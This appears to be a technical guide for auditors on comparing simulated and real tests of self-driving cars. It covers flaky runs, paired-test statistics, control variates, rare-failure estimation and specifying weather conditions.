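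Track runs rarely follow the plan exactly, so the researchers also extracted the values that had actually occurred in several runs and simulated those. This removes much of the staging error from the comparison, but some differences remained. Apollo would not start from the real car's position in the simulator, so they had to move the simulated car slightly. Apollo also ran on a different computer, and the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully account for a slight uphill slope.

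### Separating run-to-run variation from the reality gap

An auditor can repeat a simulated test with identical settings and get a different verdict. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrent programs as causes in the simulator. The system under test may also make random choices.

Estimates of how many simulated tests are unstable differ widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5% of tests were unstable, depending on the definition of failure. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a study by Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator were potentially unstable.

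An auditor can mistake verdicts that vary from run to run for a reality gap. Suppose a system fails a scenario in 30% of runs both in simulation and in reality, so the simulator reproduces the failure rate exactly. If the auditor runs the scenario once in each, the two verdicts will differ with a probability of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%.

The auditor should therefore repeat both the simulated and the real test, and compare the difference between them with the variation within each. Fremont and colleagues did this for four track runs, simulating each one five times with the values extracted from its recording. They measured how far the car's paths differed in two ways. The Skorokhod distance gives the worst mismatch in position or time, so a path that is 1 metre off at one point, or 1 second late throughout, scores 1. Dynamic time warping aligns the two paths in time and gives an average mismatch.

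| Track run | Worst mismatch: track and simulation | Worst mismatch: between simulations | Average mismatch: track and simulation | Average mismatch: between simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| Simulated pass, run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Simulated failure, run 1 (collision) | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| Simulated failure, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

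By the average measure, the track runs differed from the simulations at least 3.5 times as much as the simulations differed from each other, so there was a real gap. By the worst-mismatch measure, the ratio was as low as 1.5. An auditor who compared a single simulation with a single track run could therefore have mistaken much of the ordinary variation for a gap.

The simulator in this study was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. To find out which part of a setup varies, an auditor can send the simulator the same recorded commands several times. If the car's path still differs between runs, the simulator is at least partly responsible. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), which found significant variation in CARLA, recommends measuring the largest deviation in any road user's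 path.

Real runs vary as well. In one test that Fremont and colleagues ran five times on the track, the smallest distances were 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05 and 8.48 metres, while the original simulation gave 4.78. The real average is 8.46 metres and the standard deviation s is 3.9, which gives a 95% interval of

8.46 ± 2.78 × s / √5 = 8.46 ± 4.85

or about 3.6 to 13.3 metres. The simulated value lies inside the interval, so five runs are too few to show that the simulation was wrong about the average.

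An auditor should keep tests whose results change between runs and report the share of runs that fail, because the driving system itself may cause the changes, for example by wavering between braking and driving on. Some researchers discard such tests, which may suit a study that needs clean data.

Another approach is to run each test in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes this because a verdict should be more reliable when both simulators agree on it. It also warns that an optimiser using only one simulator may favour unstable tests. Simulators that agree with each other may still not match reality, since both may contain the same error. Similarly, repeating a simulation reduces random variation but does not correct a wrong model.

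### The same small car in four setups

Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) used a model car to compare software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests with ordinary driving on an indoor track. They tested an end-to-end system and a modular one. The end-to-end system was a network that learned to steer from nearly 180,000 camera images, all based on real laps in one room. The modular system used a depth sensor, grouped nearby points into obstacles by a fixed rule and planned a path around them. Its perception was not learned, so its results concern sensor simulation more than neural network behaviour.

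Both systems had to stay on the track and avoid two obstacles. In the easy scenario, the obstacles stood in clear view on straight sections. In the hard one, the first stood in a bend and the second just beyond it. A third scenario used a different room, with a floor, lane markings and background that the end-to-end network had never seen. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track:

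| System and scenario | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

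The study's 311 runs consist of these 110, 16 more described below, 95 tests of the car's motion and 90 tests of its sensor data.

An auditor relying on software-in-the-loop tests would have rejected the end-to-end system in the hard scenario, where the real car always succeeded, and accepted it in the new room, where the real car always failed. The vehicle-in-the-loop runs help explain the false alarms. They combined the real car's motors and steering with simulated images, and the car still failed every time. It passed every time with mixed images, which combined real images with virtual obstacles. The simulated images of obstacles had a structural similarity of only 0.21 to the real ones, compared with 0.93 for the mixed images, on a measure where identical images score 1.

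In the new room, the simulation made the network look more reliable than it was. The researchers think the simulation's plain, unchanging surroundings hid the differences that caused the network to make mistakes in the real room.

Failure counts can still be similar when the failures themselves differ. The modular system failed twice in vehicle-in-the-loop tests, but not at the places where the real car failed. In mixed reality, it had two collisions and two departures from the track, like the real car, and the collisions happened at the same obstacle. The departures happened at slightly different points, and it covered 75% of the track on average in mixed reality, compared with 62% in reality.

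#### Comparing the paths

The researchers also compared the cars' paths by their Fréchet distance. Imagine two people walking along two paths from start to finish, joined by a rope. Either may slow down or stop, but neither may turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest rope that lets both finish. For paths P and Q, it is

F(P, Q) = min over α, β of max over t of |P(α(t)) − Q(β(t))|

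Here α and β describe how the two people progress along their paths as t runs from 0 to 1. Parallel paths 30 centimetres apart have a Fréchet distance of 30 centimetres. The measure ignores speed, so a car that follows the right path but brakes too late can still have a distance of zero.

| Distance from the real path (m) | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
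| End-to-end, easy | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| End-to-end, hard | 3.25 | 3.55 | 0.30 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3.73 | not run | 0.40 |
| Modular, easy | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Modular, hard | 1.37 | 1.49 | 0.84 |
| Modular, new room | 0.37 | not run | 0.15 |

The Fréchet distance compares the two paths all the way to their ends, so it can be large if one car crashes halfway round and the other finishes, even if they followed the same line up to the crash. The largest values in the table may therefore partly reflect the failures themselves, so they are not fully separate evidence of a gap.

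#### Locating the cause

Either perception or the car's motion could have explained why the simulation missed the modular system's failures. The motion model had large errors. Given the same throttle commands, the real car travelled 2.87 metres and the simulated car travelled 0.87 metres further. In left turns, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres and the simulated car's was 0.81 metres smaller.

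To separate the two explanations, the researchers ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what changes. They bypassed the perception stage and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, then repeated the hard scenario eight times in simulation and eight times on the real car:

| Obstacle positions | Simulated failures | Real failures | Path difference |
|---|---|---|---|
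| From the perception stage | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 1.37 m |
| True positions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.25 m |

The real car kept the same motors, tyres and planner, but its failures disappeared, which places the cause between the depth sensor and the list of obstacles. The remaining difference in path was small, which suggests that the errors in the motion model mattered little here, probably because the controller corrected the car's course as it drove.

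The planner may have been worth fixing as well as perception. The researchers attribute the failures to obstacles that appeared late, and a more cautious planner might have coped with them. The fall from 1.37 to 0.25 metres may also be partly because no runs ended early. An auditor cannot repeat this experiment on an end-to-end system that has no list of obstacles to replace, but can still change the images and the motion separately, as in the four setups.

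#### How much a handful of runs can prove

With so few runs, some differences between setups could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the setup made no difference. In the hard scenario, the modular system had four failures in 16 runs, eight simulated and eight real. Four failures can fall among 16 runs in 1,820 ways, and in 70 of these all four are in the real runs. In another 70, all four are in the simulated runs, so

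p = (70 + 70) / 1,820 = 0.077

This p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the verdicts alone do not establish false confidence. The end-to-end system failed all five simulated runs and none of the five real ones, which gives p = 2/252 = 0.008, strong evidence of a difference. For the new room, p = 2/20 = 0.10, the lowest value possible with three runs in each setup.

Equal failure counts are also weak evidence that the true failure rates match. Four failures in eight runs give a Wilson interval of about 22 to 78%, so the rates in mixed reality and on the real car could still be far apart. The difference between two failures in eight vehicle-in-the-loop runs and four in eight real runs could easily be chance (p = 0.61). The case for mixed reality depends on its results across all the scenarios and on its paths and sensor data, which were closer to those of the real car.

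More simulated runs would have improved the comparison with little extra effort. If the modular system had passed 80 simulated runs instead of eight, the same four failures in eight real runs would have given p = 0.00003. The simulated runs would need realistic variations in starting position and sensor noise, because 80 identical runs count as one. Detecting rarer failures also requires more real runs. If a system fails 10% of real runs and no simulated ones, the auditor would need about 60 of each to expect a p-value below 0.05.

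The experiment is good evidence that a simulated test result can be wrong in either direction, but it does not show how often this happens with full-size cars, because it used one small car, two indoor tracks and simple scenarios without moving traffic. The researchers acknowledge that their simulator's plain graphics may have widened the gap between simulation and reality. They expect similar problems, though to a different degree, with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles.

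### Many more pairs on a simpler task

Stocco and colleagues' earlier experiment has far more pairs (285) but tested only lane keeping. Their model car drove at up to 5 km/h around an 11-metre track with no obstacles. They altered the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, noise and fog, each at five strengths. For each effect and strength, they drove one lap in simulation and one in reality with each of three network designs.

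Each failure's score depended on how early the car left the track and whether it recovered. The scores matched in 165 of the 285 pairs of simulated and real tests, or 58%. The real car did worse in 76 pairs and the simulated car in 44.

The simulated car passed 88 of the 285 tests and the real car passed 79. These totals alone would hide most of the disagreement, because the real car failed 25 tests that the simulated car passed, and must have passed around 16 that the simulated car failed. An auditor should therefore compare the two verdicts for each test.

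The direction of the error also depended on the kind of disturbance. In another 36 pairs, the researchers added a pattern designed to make the network steer the wrong way. The simulated car did worse in 16 of them and the real car in none. The researchers suggest that noise and variety in real images make such an attack less effective. A simulator can understate the effect of blur and overstate the effect of attacks, so one correction factor would not fix both errors.

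A serious limitation for an auditor is that the researchers trained two networks of the same design, one on simulated images and one on real ones, instead of testing one network in both environments. Some disagreements between the simulated and real tests may therefore come from the training. The researchers also ran only one lap per condition in each environment, so the results cannot separate the gap between simulation and reality from ordinary variation between laps.

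### One detector on real and simulated scans

In another earlier study, *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023) compared object detection on real and simulated LiDAR scans but did not evaluate driving. They took real scans from self-driving race cars in Las Vegas and used the cars' recorded positions to recreate the same moments in a simulator. They trained one type of detector five times on real scans and five times on simulated ones, then tested every version on both.

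The score is average precision, which summarises precision and recall in one number. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70%:

| Trained on | Tested on real scans | Tested on simulated scans |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 52.0% | 62.5% |
| Simulated scans | 38.2% | 96.8% |

In the first row, a detector trained on real data scored more than ten percentage points higher in simulation than on real scans of the same scenes. In the second row, a detector trained on data from the simulator scored almost perfectly in simulation but did badly on real scans, which shows that simulated results can mislead when the simulator also supplied the training data.

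The gap between real and simulated results grew with distance. When the researchers trained and tested on real scans, the score fell from 90% within 33 metres to 16% beyond 67 metres. When they used simulated scans for both, it fell only from nearly 100% to 89%, because distant cars kept a clearer shape. Some of the decline on real scans may come from errors in the reference data. The researchers placed the reference boxes automatically, and some were wrong, especially at long range, with an error of about 0.8 metres in one frame.

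They also tried to make the simulated scans more realistic. Adding random distance errors with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres raised the simulation-trained detector's score on real scans from 38.2% to 41.6%. Deleting a fifth of the points improved the Chamfer distance between simulated and real scans but slightly lowered the detector's score, so an auditor relying on Chamfer distance would have kept a change that made the detector worse.

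### Why the rates cannot be pooled

In all three driving experiments, some simulated passes failed in reality and some simulated failures did not recur. The rates vary widely:

| Experiment | Simulated passes that failed in reality | Simulated failures that did not recur |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size car on a track, 2020 | 1 of 15 runs | 3 of 8 runs |
| Model car with altered images, 2021 | 25 of 86 pairs | roughly 1 in 11 pairs |
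| Model car in four setups, 2025 (software-in-the-loop only) | 7 of 24 runs | 5 of 5 runs |

The middle column adds up to 33 of 125, or 26%, but this rate doesn't apply to any particular car. More than two thirds of the cases come from one experiment, in which different networks drove in simulation and in reality. The experiments also used different definitions of failure. Fremont and colleagues counted any approach within 2.5 metres, measured from centre to centre, as a failure, even though a pedestrian that close could be safely beside the car. The model cars failed by leaving the track or, in the 2025 experiment, by hitting something.

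The choice of tests affects the rates just as much. Fremont and colleagues deliberately took two of their seven tests from the 2% that failed in simulation. They would probably have found more false confidence if more of the tests that passed in simulation had come from the edge of the failure region, and less if more had come from the middle of the safe region.

The causes differed as well. In the 2025 experiment, perception errors caused the modular system's failures. Fremont and colleagues attributed four of their six unsafe track runs to planning, because Apollo alternated between giving way and driving on. They attributed another to a wrong prediction and only one, the collision, to a missed pedestrian.

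Recent evidence from full-size cars is limited. Lambertenghi and colleagues' review of 235 studies lists 132 that compared simulation and reality directly or in matched tests, but only eight that reported pass/fail rates or how often a human had to take over. The review classifies three of those eight as using a full-size vehicle, including a 2026 study by Arango and colleagues. Sagmeister and colleagues' race-car study compared the car's path errors in simulation and reality rather than pass/fail results.

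The review calls for shared collections of paired tests that report all four cells of the table and separate routine scenarios from those close to failure. Until such collections exist for comparable cars, an auditor needs paired tests of the system under audit, judged by the criterion in that system's requirement. The auditor can use a published rate from another vehicle to help plan how many tests to repeat, but not as a substitute for the tests.

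## Combining simulated and real results in one estimate

A requirement such as "fewer than 1% of runs end in contact" refers to the real car's failure rate. An auditor with 200 real runs and 20,000 simulated ones will want to use both to estimate that rate. Pooling them is the simplest method, but it leaves the simulator's errors uncorrected in the estimate.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give an invented example in which 500 real scenarios produce 17 near misses (3.4%) and 2,000 comparable simulated ones produce 45 (2.25%). The real runs alone give a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.0%. Pooling all 2,500 runs would narrow this to 1.9 to 3.1%, but four fifths of those runs come from the simulator. Later in the example, an improved simulator runs 50,000 scenarios and gives an interval of 2.69 to 2.98%, which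 describes only the simulator's failure rate.

### Using simulation to correct the real average

A better method takes the average from the real runs and uses simulation only to correct for luck in the choice of scenarios. By chance, the 200 real runs may have involved slightly easier scenarios than usual. The simulator can detect this if the simulated car also does better on those 200 scenarios than on the other 20,000. The auditor then adjusts the real average accordingly:

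estimate = F − b × (G − G′)

F is the average real outcome over the n paired runs, G is the average simulated outcome over the same n scenarios, and G′ is the average simulated outcome over the N scenarios that ran only in simulation. The coefficient b scales the correction. Statisticians call the simulated outcome a control variate.

If both groups of scenarios come from the same distribution, G and G′ have the same expected value, so the correction is zero on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any b fixed in advance, even if the simulator is biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes for the same formula.

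The choice of b affects the precision. Let s be the standard deviation of the real outcomes, t that of the simulated outcomes, and r the correlation between the two on the paired runs. The variance of the estimate is

(s² − 2brst + b²t²) / n + b²t² / N

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best value:

b = r × (s / t) × N / (N + n)

With this b, the variance becomes

(s² / n) × (1 − r² × N / (N + n))

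The real runs alone have a variance of s²/n, so dividing n by the factor in the second pair of brackets gives the effective number of real runs, which is how many would give the same precision without simulation. For n = 200, N = 20,000 and r = 0.8, the factor is 1 − 0.64 × 0.990 = 0.366, so the combined estimate is as precise as one from 200 / 0.366, or about 546, real runs. With r = 0.3, the effective number is only about 220.

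| Simulated-only runs | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 218 | 297 | 478 | 1,114 |
| 20,000 | 220 | 311 | 546 | 1,879 |
| Unlimited | 220 | 313 | 556 | 2,051 |

Beyond a few thousand simulated runs, raising the correlation usually helps more than adding runs.

#### Why a constant error does no harm

Suppose the outcome is the distance left in front of a pedestrian dummy when the car stops, with a negative value if the car stops beyond the dummy. In 200 real runs the average is 2.60 metres, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The simulator gives an average of 3.30 metres on the same scenarios and 3.20 on the other 20,000, also with a standard deviation of 1.5. With r = 0.8, b is 0.79, and the estimate is

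2.60 − 0.79 × (3.30 − 3.20) = 2.52 metres

The 95% interval narrows from ±0.21 to ±0.13 metres. The simulator is too optimistic by 0.7 metres on the paired runs, but this does not affect the estimate. If it were too optimistic by 5.7 metres, both simulated averages would rise by 5 metres and their difference would still be 0.10 metres.

Correlation matters because the correction depends on the simulator distinguishing hard scenarios from easy ones. A simulator that gets the average right but ranks scenarios at random has r = 0 and does not improve the estimate. In the lane-keeping experiment by Stocco and colleagues, the counts of passes and failures imply a correlation of roughly 0.65, even though the simulated and real verdicts differed in many individual cases.

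Random variation between runs lowers r, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes. Suppose r is 0.55 and half the variance of a simulated outcome is noise that changes from run to run. Averaging 20 simulated runs of each scenario would raise r to about 0.76. If the auditor spreads the 20,000 simulated-only runs over 1,000 scenarios, the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 385 real runs alone, instead of 285, even though N, the number of simulated-only scenarios, falls to 1,000.

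#### Choosing b from the same data

Prediction-powered inference applies the same correction when a machine-learning model labels a large dataset and people check a small part of it. Its original form sets b to 1, which can make the estimate less precise. In the example with equal standard deviations, the 200 runs would still be worth 488 if r = 0.8, but only 142 if r = 0.3.

A later form of the correction estimates b, the weight on the simulated results, from the paired runs, which adds some error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that the correction then improves on the real runs alone only if r, the correlation between paired results, exceeds 1/√(n − 2) in absolute value. This assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve and simulated runs are practically unlimited. The threshold is 0.07 with n = 200 pairs and 0.24 with 20.

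Using the same pairs to choose b and to calculate the interval can also make the interval too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labelled examples and a correlation of 0.81, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labelled data alone. The remedy is to split the pairs in half, use each half to choose b for the other, and average the two estimates. Splitting raises the thresholds to 0.10 and 0.35.

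### What the method has saved in practice

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied control variates to real driving data at NVIDIA. It combined 138 recorded drives through intersections with a simulated reconstruction of each and 781 further simulated drives. This reduced the variance of the estimated average closest distance to another vehicle by 82.9%, which is probably the origin of the 83% that NVIDIA quotes for AlpaSim. Matching that precision without simulation would have required 807 real drives. Across two measures and two kinds of road, the variance reductions ranged from 69.5% to 82.9%.

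The correlation at the intersections was 0.995, but an auditor should not expect one that high for every measure. The simulator rebuilt each scene from the recorded drive, so it probably reproduced much of the traffic that determined the distance to the nearest vehicle. It may be much worse at predicting whether a car brakes in time for a pedestrian.

The researchers also tested a walking robot, measuring its error in following speed commands in 200 real trials and in matching simulations. The correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and adding 400 more simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed. They then used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but because those 50 pairs could no longer contribute to the estimate, its variance was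 only about 6% lower than with real trials alone.

The test that is easier to run can also be open-loop. For scenes near long vehicles, Luo and colleagues used open-loop scores to help estimate the average path error in closed-loop simulation. The two measures had a correlation of 0.79, and 350 closed-loop runs with open-loop counterparts were as informative as 715 closed-loop runs alone.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used prediction-powered inference with a robot arm that picked up objects. They combined 60 paired trials with up to 700 further simulations for one control network and about 2,100 for another:

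| What controlled the arm | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a single task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose network, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| The same network, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

With the best b, a correlation of 0.72 should make 60 trials equivalent to about 115, but a saving of 25% makes them equivalent to only about 80. The researchers in effect fixed b at 1 and used wider intervals that remain valid for small samples. They also tested ordinary control-variate intervals, using one simulator in place of reality, and the results suggested that those intervals could become less reliable as the number of simulations grew. An auditor should therefore treat the formula's effective number of trials as the best case and ask how the developer calculated the interval.

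### When the correction goes wrong

The paired scenarios must come from the same distribution as the rest. An auditor who repeats mainly the tests that came close to failing, which is sensible when looking for false confidence, breaks this condition. Suppose one scenario in ten is hard. The real car fails 30% of the hard scenarios and 1% of the others, or 3.9% overall, and the simulated car fails 20% and 1%, or 2.9% overall. If all the pairs are hard and b is 0.8, the estimate is

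30 − 0.8 × (20 − 2.9) = 16.3%

This is more than four times the true rate. If the auditor instead takes half the pairs from each group, weights can correct the estimate. Each run's weight is its group's share of real driving divided by that group's share of the pairs, which is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for hard scenarios and 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for the others. With these weights, the expected estimate is again 3.9%.

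Weights cannot make up for a group of scenarios with no real runs. Suppose the test track closes at dusk but half the simulated scenarios take place at night. If the real car would fail 2% of daytime runs and 10% of night runs, while the simulated car fails 2% of both, the estimate is 2% but the true rate is 6%.

The test team must not drop pairs because of their results. Suppose the car fails 10 of 200 real runs, and the team discards four of the failures because the dummy started late, without checking whether it also started late in runs the car passed. The measured failure rate falls from 5% to 3.1%. If the car passed those four scenarios in simulation, discarding them also raises the correlation between simulated and real results, so the interval narrows around a wrong value. The test plan should state in advance how late the dummy may start, and someone who has not seen the results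 should apply the rule.

The driving software must also stay the same, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires of any testing that supports a reliability claim. Suppose the old version failed 5% of the real paired runs and 6% of the simulated ones. The developer then retrains the network and runs the 20,000 other simulations with the new version, which fails 3% of them. With b = 0.8, the estimate is 5 − 0.8 × (6 − 3) = 2.6%. But if the retraining only improved how the network processes the simulator's graphics, the real rate is still 5%. Luo and colleagues allow an older version's results as the proxy measurement, provided that the real outcomes come from the current version and all the proxy results come from the same older version.

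The simulator must also stay the same across the paired runs and the other runs. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that an update can bring it closer to reality in some conditions and change how well its results agree with real ones in others.

### Failures too rare to appear in the real runs

If the car passes all 200 real runs, every real outcome is the same. The correlation is then undefined, because its formula divides by the standard deviation of the real outcomes, which is zero. The usual variance formula would also give an interval of zero width around a failure rate of zero, as if 200 passes proved that the car never fails. By the formula for failure-free miles, the real upper bound at 95% confidence is

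1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.5%

The bound stays there whether the auditor adds 20,000 simulated runs or 20 million, unless other evidence shows that simulated failures predict real ones.

A single real failure barely helps, because that one run decides whether the simulator appears useful. Suppose the simulated car fails 10 of the 200 paired scenarios and the real car fails one. The measured correlation is 0.31 if the real failure is among those 10 and −0.02 if it is not. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports a related problem on one dataset with rare events and few labels, where intervals that relied on predictions contained the true value far less often than intended.

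Zhao and colleagues warn that a small real sample may make a poor simulator look good. If failures are rare, 200 real runs will usually contain none, and a simulator that also produces none will seem to match the real results perfectly.

A graded outcome such as stopping distance varies even when the car never fails, so the auditor can still measure the correlation. But the method estimates the average distance, which does not determine the failure rate. If the distances follow a bell curve with an average of 2.52 metres and a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, the car stops too late in almost 5% of runs. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, it almost never does. Luo and colleagues say their method covers only averages and leave such extremes to future work.

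### Importance sampling

Rare failures are a problem within simulation too. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that estimating a probability of one in 1,000 with a relative error of 1% takes 10 million random samples. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road and giving each one a smaller weight:

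failure rate = (1 / N) × Σ p(x) / q(x), summed over the failed runs

Here p(x) is the probability of scenario x on the road and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a van in one scenario in 1,000, and the simulated car fails 10% of these scenarios and passes all others. The failure rate is then one in 10,000, so 2,000 ordinary runs would produce 0.2 failures on average. If the auditor instead draws half of the 2,000 runs from the dangerous scenarios, about 100 fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 2,000, or one in 10,000. Its standard error is about 10% of the rate, and ordinary runs would need about a million to be as precise.

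*Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates in Overtaking Scenarios* (2022) describes a simulated overtaking test in which 385 runs with importance sampling matched the precision of 55,000 ordinary runs. Adding control variates reduced the number to 12. An auditor should be wary of a verdict based on 12 runs, because so few are unlikely to expose behaviour that the control variates do not predict.

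In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) applied a similar idea to whole traffic scenes. They trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments, which reduced the test miles needed without biasing the estimate.

These savings depend on knowing p. If children run out twice as often as the auditor assumed, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. An auditor can check a traffic model by comparing its crash rate with police records. For a single roundabout, *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports 1.25 simulated crashes per 10,000 kilometres and 1.21 real ones. That is encouraging, but it does not validate the model for a whole city. The test must also be able to produce every kind of scenario in which the car fails. If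 q is zero for cyclists at dusk, the total omits the car's failures in those scenarios, and the result does not show that they are missing.

Even with the correct p and q, the result is the failure rate of the simulated car. The auditor can apply the same weights to real runs, but the 1.5% limit remains. Suppose dangerous scenarios make up 2% of driving and the auditor spends all 200 real runs on them without seeing a failure. Those scenarios then contribute at most 0.03 percentage points to the overall failure rate, but the other 98% of driving remains untested in the real car. If the auditor splits the runs equally, the overall bound is about 2.9%, because only 100 runs cover most of the driving. Concentrating on dangerous scenarios helps only if other evidence shows that the car is safe in ordinary ones.

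### Treating simulation as prior belief

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with test results. The prior can come from simulation, which makes it possible to go below the 1.5% limit. An auditor would object that the estimate may then depend mostly on the simulator.

Suppose the simulated car fails 20 of 20,000 runs, or 0.1%, and the real car fails 4 of 200, or 2%. If the true rate were 0.1%, four or more failures in 200 runs would occur by chance only about once in 18,000 attempts. The real runs therefore contradict the simulator. A common choice of prior, the beta distribution, in effect adds the simulated runs to the real ones. The assessor can reduce their influence by counting each as a fraction of a real run:

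| Value of one simulated run | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Same as a real run | 0.12% |
| One tenth of a real run | 0.27% |
| One hundredth of a real run | 1.05% |
| Nothing | 2.00% |

Here the assessor chooses how much weight to give the simulator results, and a developer who needs to show a rate below 1% could pass or fail depending on that choice. With control variates, the paired runs determine the weight.

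*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car has reached its design target. Simulation or checks of a backup safety system could justify such a belief. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this belief is least favourable to the claim being assessed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that this is more trustworthy than assuming a beta distribution, because that requires more detailed knowledge than assessors have.

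For θ, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a target g, the lowest justified confidence that the rate is below a limit p after n runs without a failure is

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / (θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

In the pedestrian requirement, p is 1%. If the design target is 0.1%, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Confidence in the target before testing | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
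| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |
| No prior (classical calculation) | 299 |

For road deaths, Zhao, Robu and colleagues found that 90% prior confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers reduced the required test distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. With 10% prior confidence, the distance rose to 476 million miles.

The method is conservative about the shape of the prior, but it takes θ as given. An auditor should ask what evidence supports the 90%, such as how often earlier cars with similarly good simulated results met their targets on the road. Without such a record, θ rests on opinion about how well the simulator predicts road performance.

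Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that conclusions can be dangerously optimistic when the test log omits failure types, even if the assessor tries to use the data conservatively. Their example is a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses two dangers, but the log records only a total of four failures. The log should therefore include each failure's type, as well as its date and software version.

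An auditor who receives a Bayesian estimate should recalculate it with several priors, including one that gives the simulation no weight. If the verdict changes among priors that the evidence supports, the auditor should leave the verdict open and ask for more real-world runs.

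## Testing robustness to weather, sensor faults and tampering

A failure rate measured in dry daylight may not hold in fog, with mud on the camera or in front of a defaced stop sign. For an audit, a system is robust if its performance stays above a stated level over a stated range of a disturbance. The claim "robust to rain" is therefore incomplete without details such as "in rain of up to 30 millimetres per hour, the car stops short of a standing pedestrian in at least 95% of runs". The trial of the traffic-sign classifier used only one strength of artificial rain, so it could not show the strength at which accuracy first fell below 90%.

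### Putting weather into physical units

The list of disturbances comes from the operational design domain, which often describes them only in words. For PRISSMA's urban shuttle, Régnier and colleagues list "light/intense rain". The auditor has to turn these descriptions into quantities that can be measured on the day of the test.

For rain, the usual quantity is intensity, which *Learning from Rendering* (2025) defines as the volume of water that falls on a given area in a given time. One millimetre per hour is one litre on each square metre every hour. For fog, it is visibility, commonly defined as the distance at which the contrast of a dark object falls to 5%. At distance d in visibility V, the share of contrast that remains is

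exp(−3.0 × d / V)

LiDAR light crosses the fog twice, so its share is roughly the square of this. For an object 30 metres away:

| Visibility | Contrast left in the camera image | LiDAR signal left, compared with clear air |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 41% | 17% |
| 75 m | 30% | 9% |
| 50 m | 17% | 3% |
| 30 m | 5% | 0.25% |

Tests in fog need to specify visibility, because definitions of fog differ. Meteorologists use the word for visibility below 1,000 metres, but a French road standard sets the limit at 400 metres, according to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020).

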